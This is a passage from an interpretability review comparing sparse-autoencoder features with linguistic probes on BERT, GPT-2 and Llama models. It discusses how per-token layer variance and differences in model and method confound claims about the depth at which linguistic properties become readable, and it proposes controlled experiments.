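They then compared the variance in layer for one token with the variance over all the tokens on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The variance is 0 for each token and 9 for the two together. The real features were close to this pattern. In models including Pythia, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B, the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens.

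Most features were thus active at a single layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens, so it is risky to give a feature one layer number. The importance curves of Yun and colleagues, for example, may draw on different tokens at each layer. A smooth curve could suggest that a feature persists through the network even if it never persists on any one word. Probing has a similar weakness, since a task's expected layer also averages over easy and hard examples.

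Lawson and colleagues' SAE allows only 32 active features per activation. A feature switches off when 32 others become stronger, even if its direction is still present, so its switching off doesn't show that the information has gone. Directions may also rotate between layers. When Lawson and colleagues mapped the activations into something closer to the last layer's format before passing them to the SAE, features stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar.

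### Model, training objective or method

Even with a perfect dictionary, a difference from the 2019 results could come from the language model. The comparisons in earlier sections hold different things fixed:

| Comparison | Model | Training objective | Method | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 probes and the dictionary of Yun and colleagues, on BERT | Same | Same | Different | All |
| Raw activations and SAE features for parts of speech, on Llama 3 8B (Bondielli and colleagues) | Same | Same | Different | Mainly layer 30 |
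| Raw activations and SAE features for 113 tasks, on Gemma 2 9B (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Same | Same | Different | Mainly layer 20 |
| Probes for inflection, on BERT and Llama 3 8B (Li and Subramani) | Different | Different | Same | All |
| Probes for clause structure, on BERT and GPT-2 (*Derivational Probing*) | Different | Different | Same | All |
| 2019 probes on BERT and *LinguaLens* on Llama 3.1 8B | Different | Different | Different | All |

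The last row is the most tempting comparison, because both studies cover many linguistic properties at every layer. It is also the hardest to interpret. Let $D$ be the relative depth at which a property becomes readable. The difference between the two studies then has two parts:

$$D_{\text{Llama, SAE}} - D_{\text{BERT, probe}} = \underbrace{D_{\text{Llama, SAE}} - D_{\text{Llama, probe}}}_{\text{effect of the method}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{Llama, probe}} - D_{\text{BERT, probe}}}_{\text{effect of the model}}$$

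Measuring both parts requires a probe on Llama. For inflection, Li and Subramani's similar curves for BERT and Llama 3 suggest that the model has little effect. For semantic roles and coreference, none of these comparisons includes a probe on Llama. The studies could even agree only because the effects of the model and the method cancel out.

The BERT comparison in the first row is cleaner, although the two studies also used different texts and different measures of depth, and examined few of the same linguistic properties.

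Models listed in the table as having different objectives usually differ in every other respect as well. BERT and Llama, for example, differ in size, training text, vocabulary and architecture, as well as training objective. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same text, one to fill in missing words and one to predict the next word, and apply both probes and sparse dictionaries to each.

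Separating the effect of the method from that of the model would take much less work. Dictionaries already exist for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could run the eight edge-probing tasks on that model twice, giving the probe raw activations in one run and SAE features in the other, with the same sentences, labels and layers. If both runs put the tasks in a similar order across layers, repeating them on a Llama with random weights, with new dictionaries trained for it, would show how much of that order depends on training.
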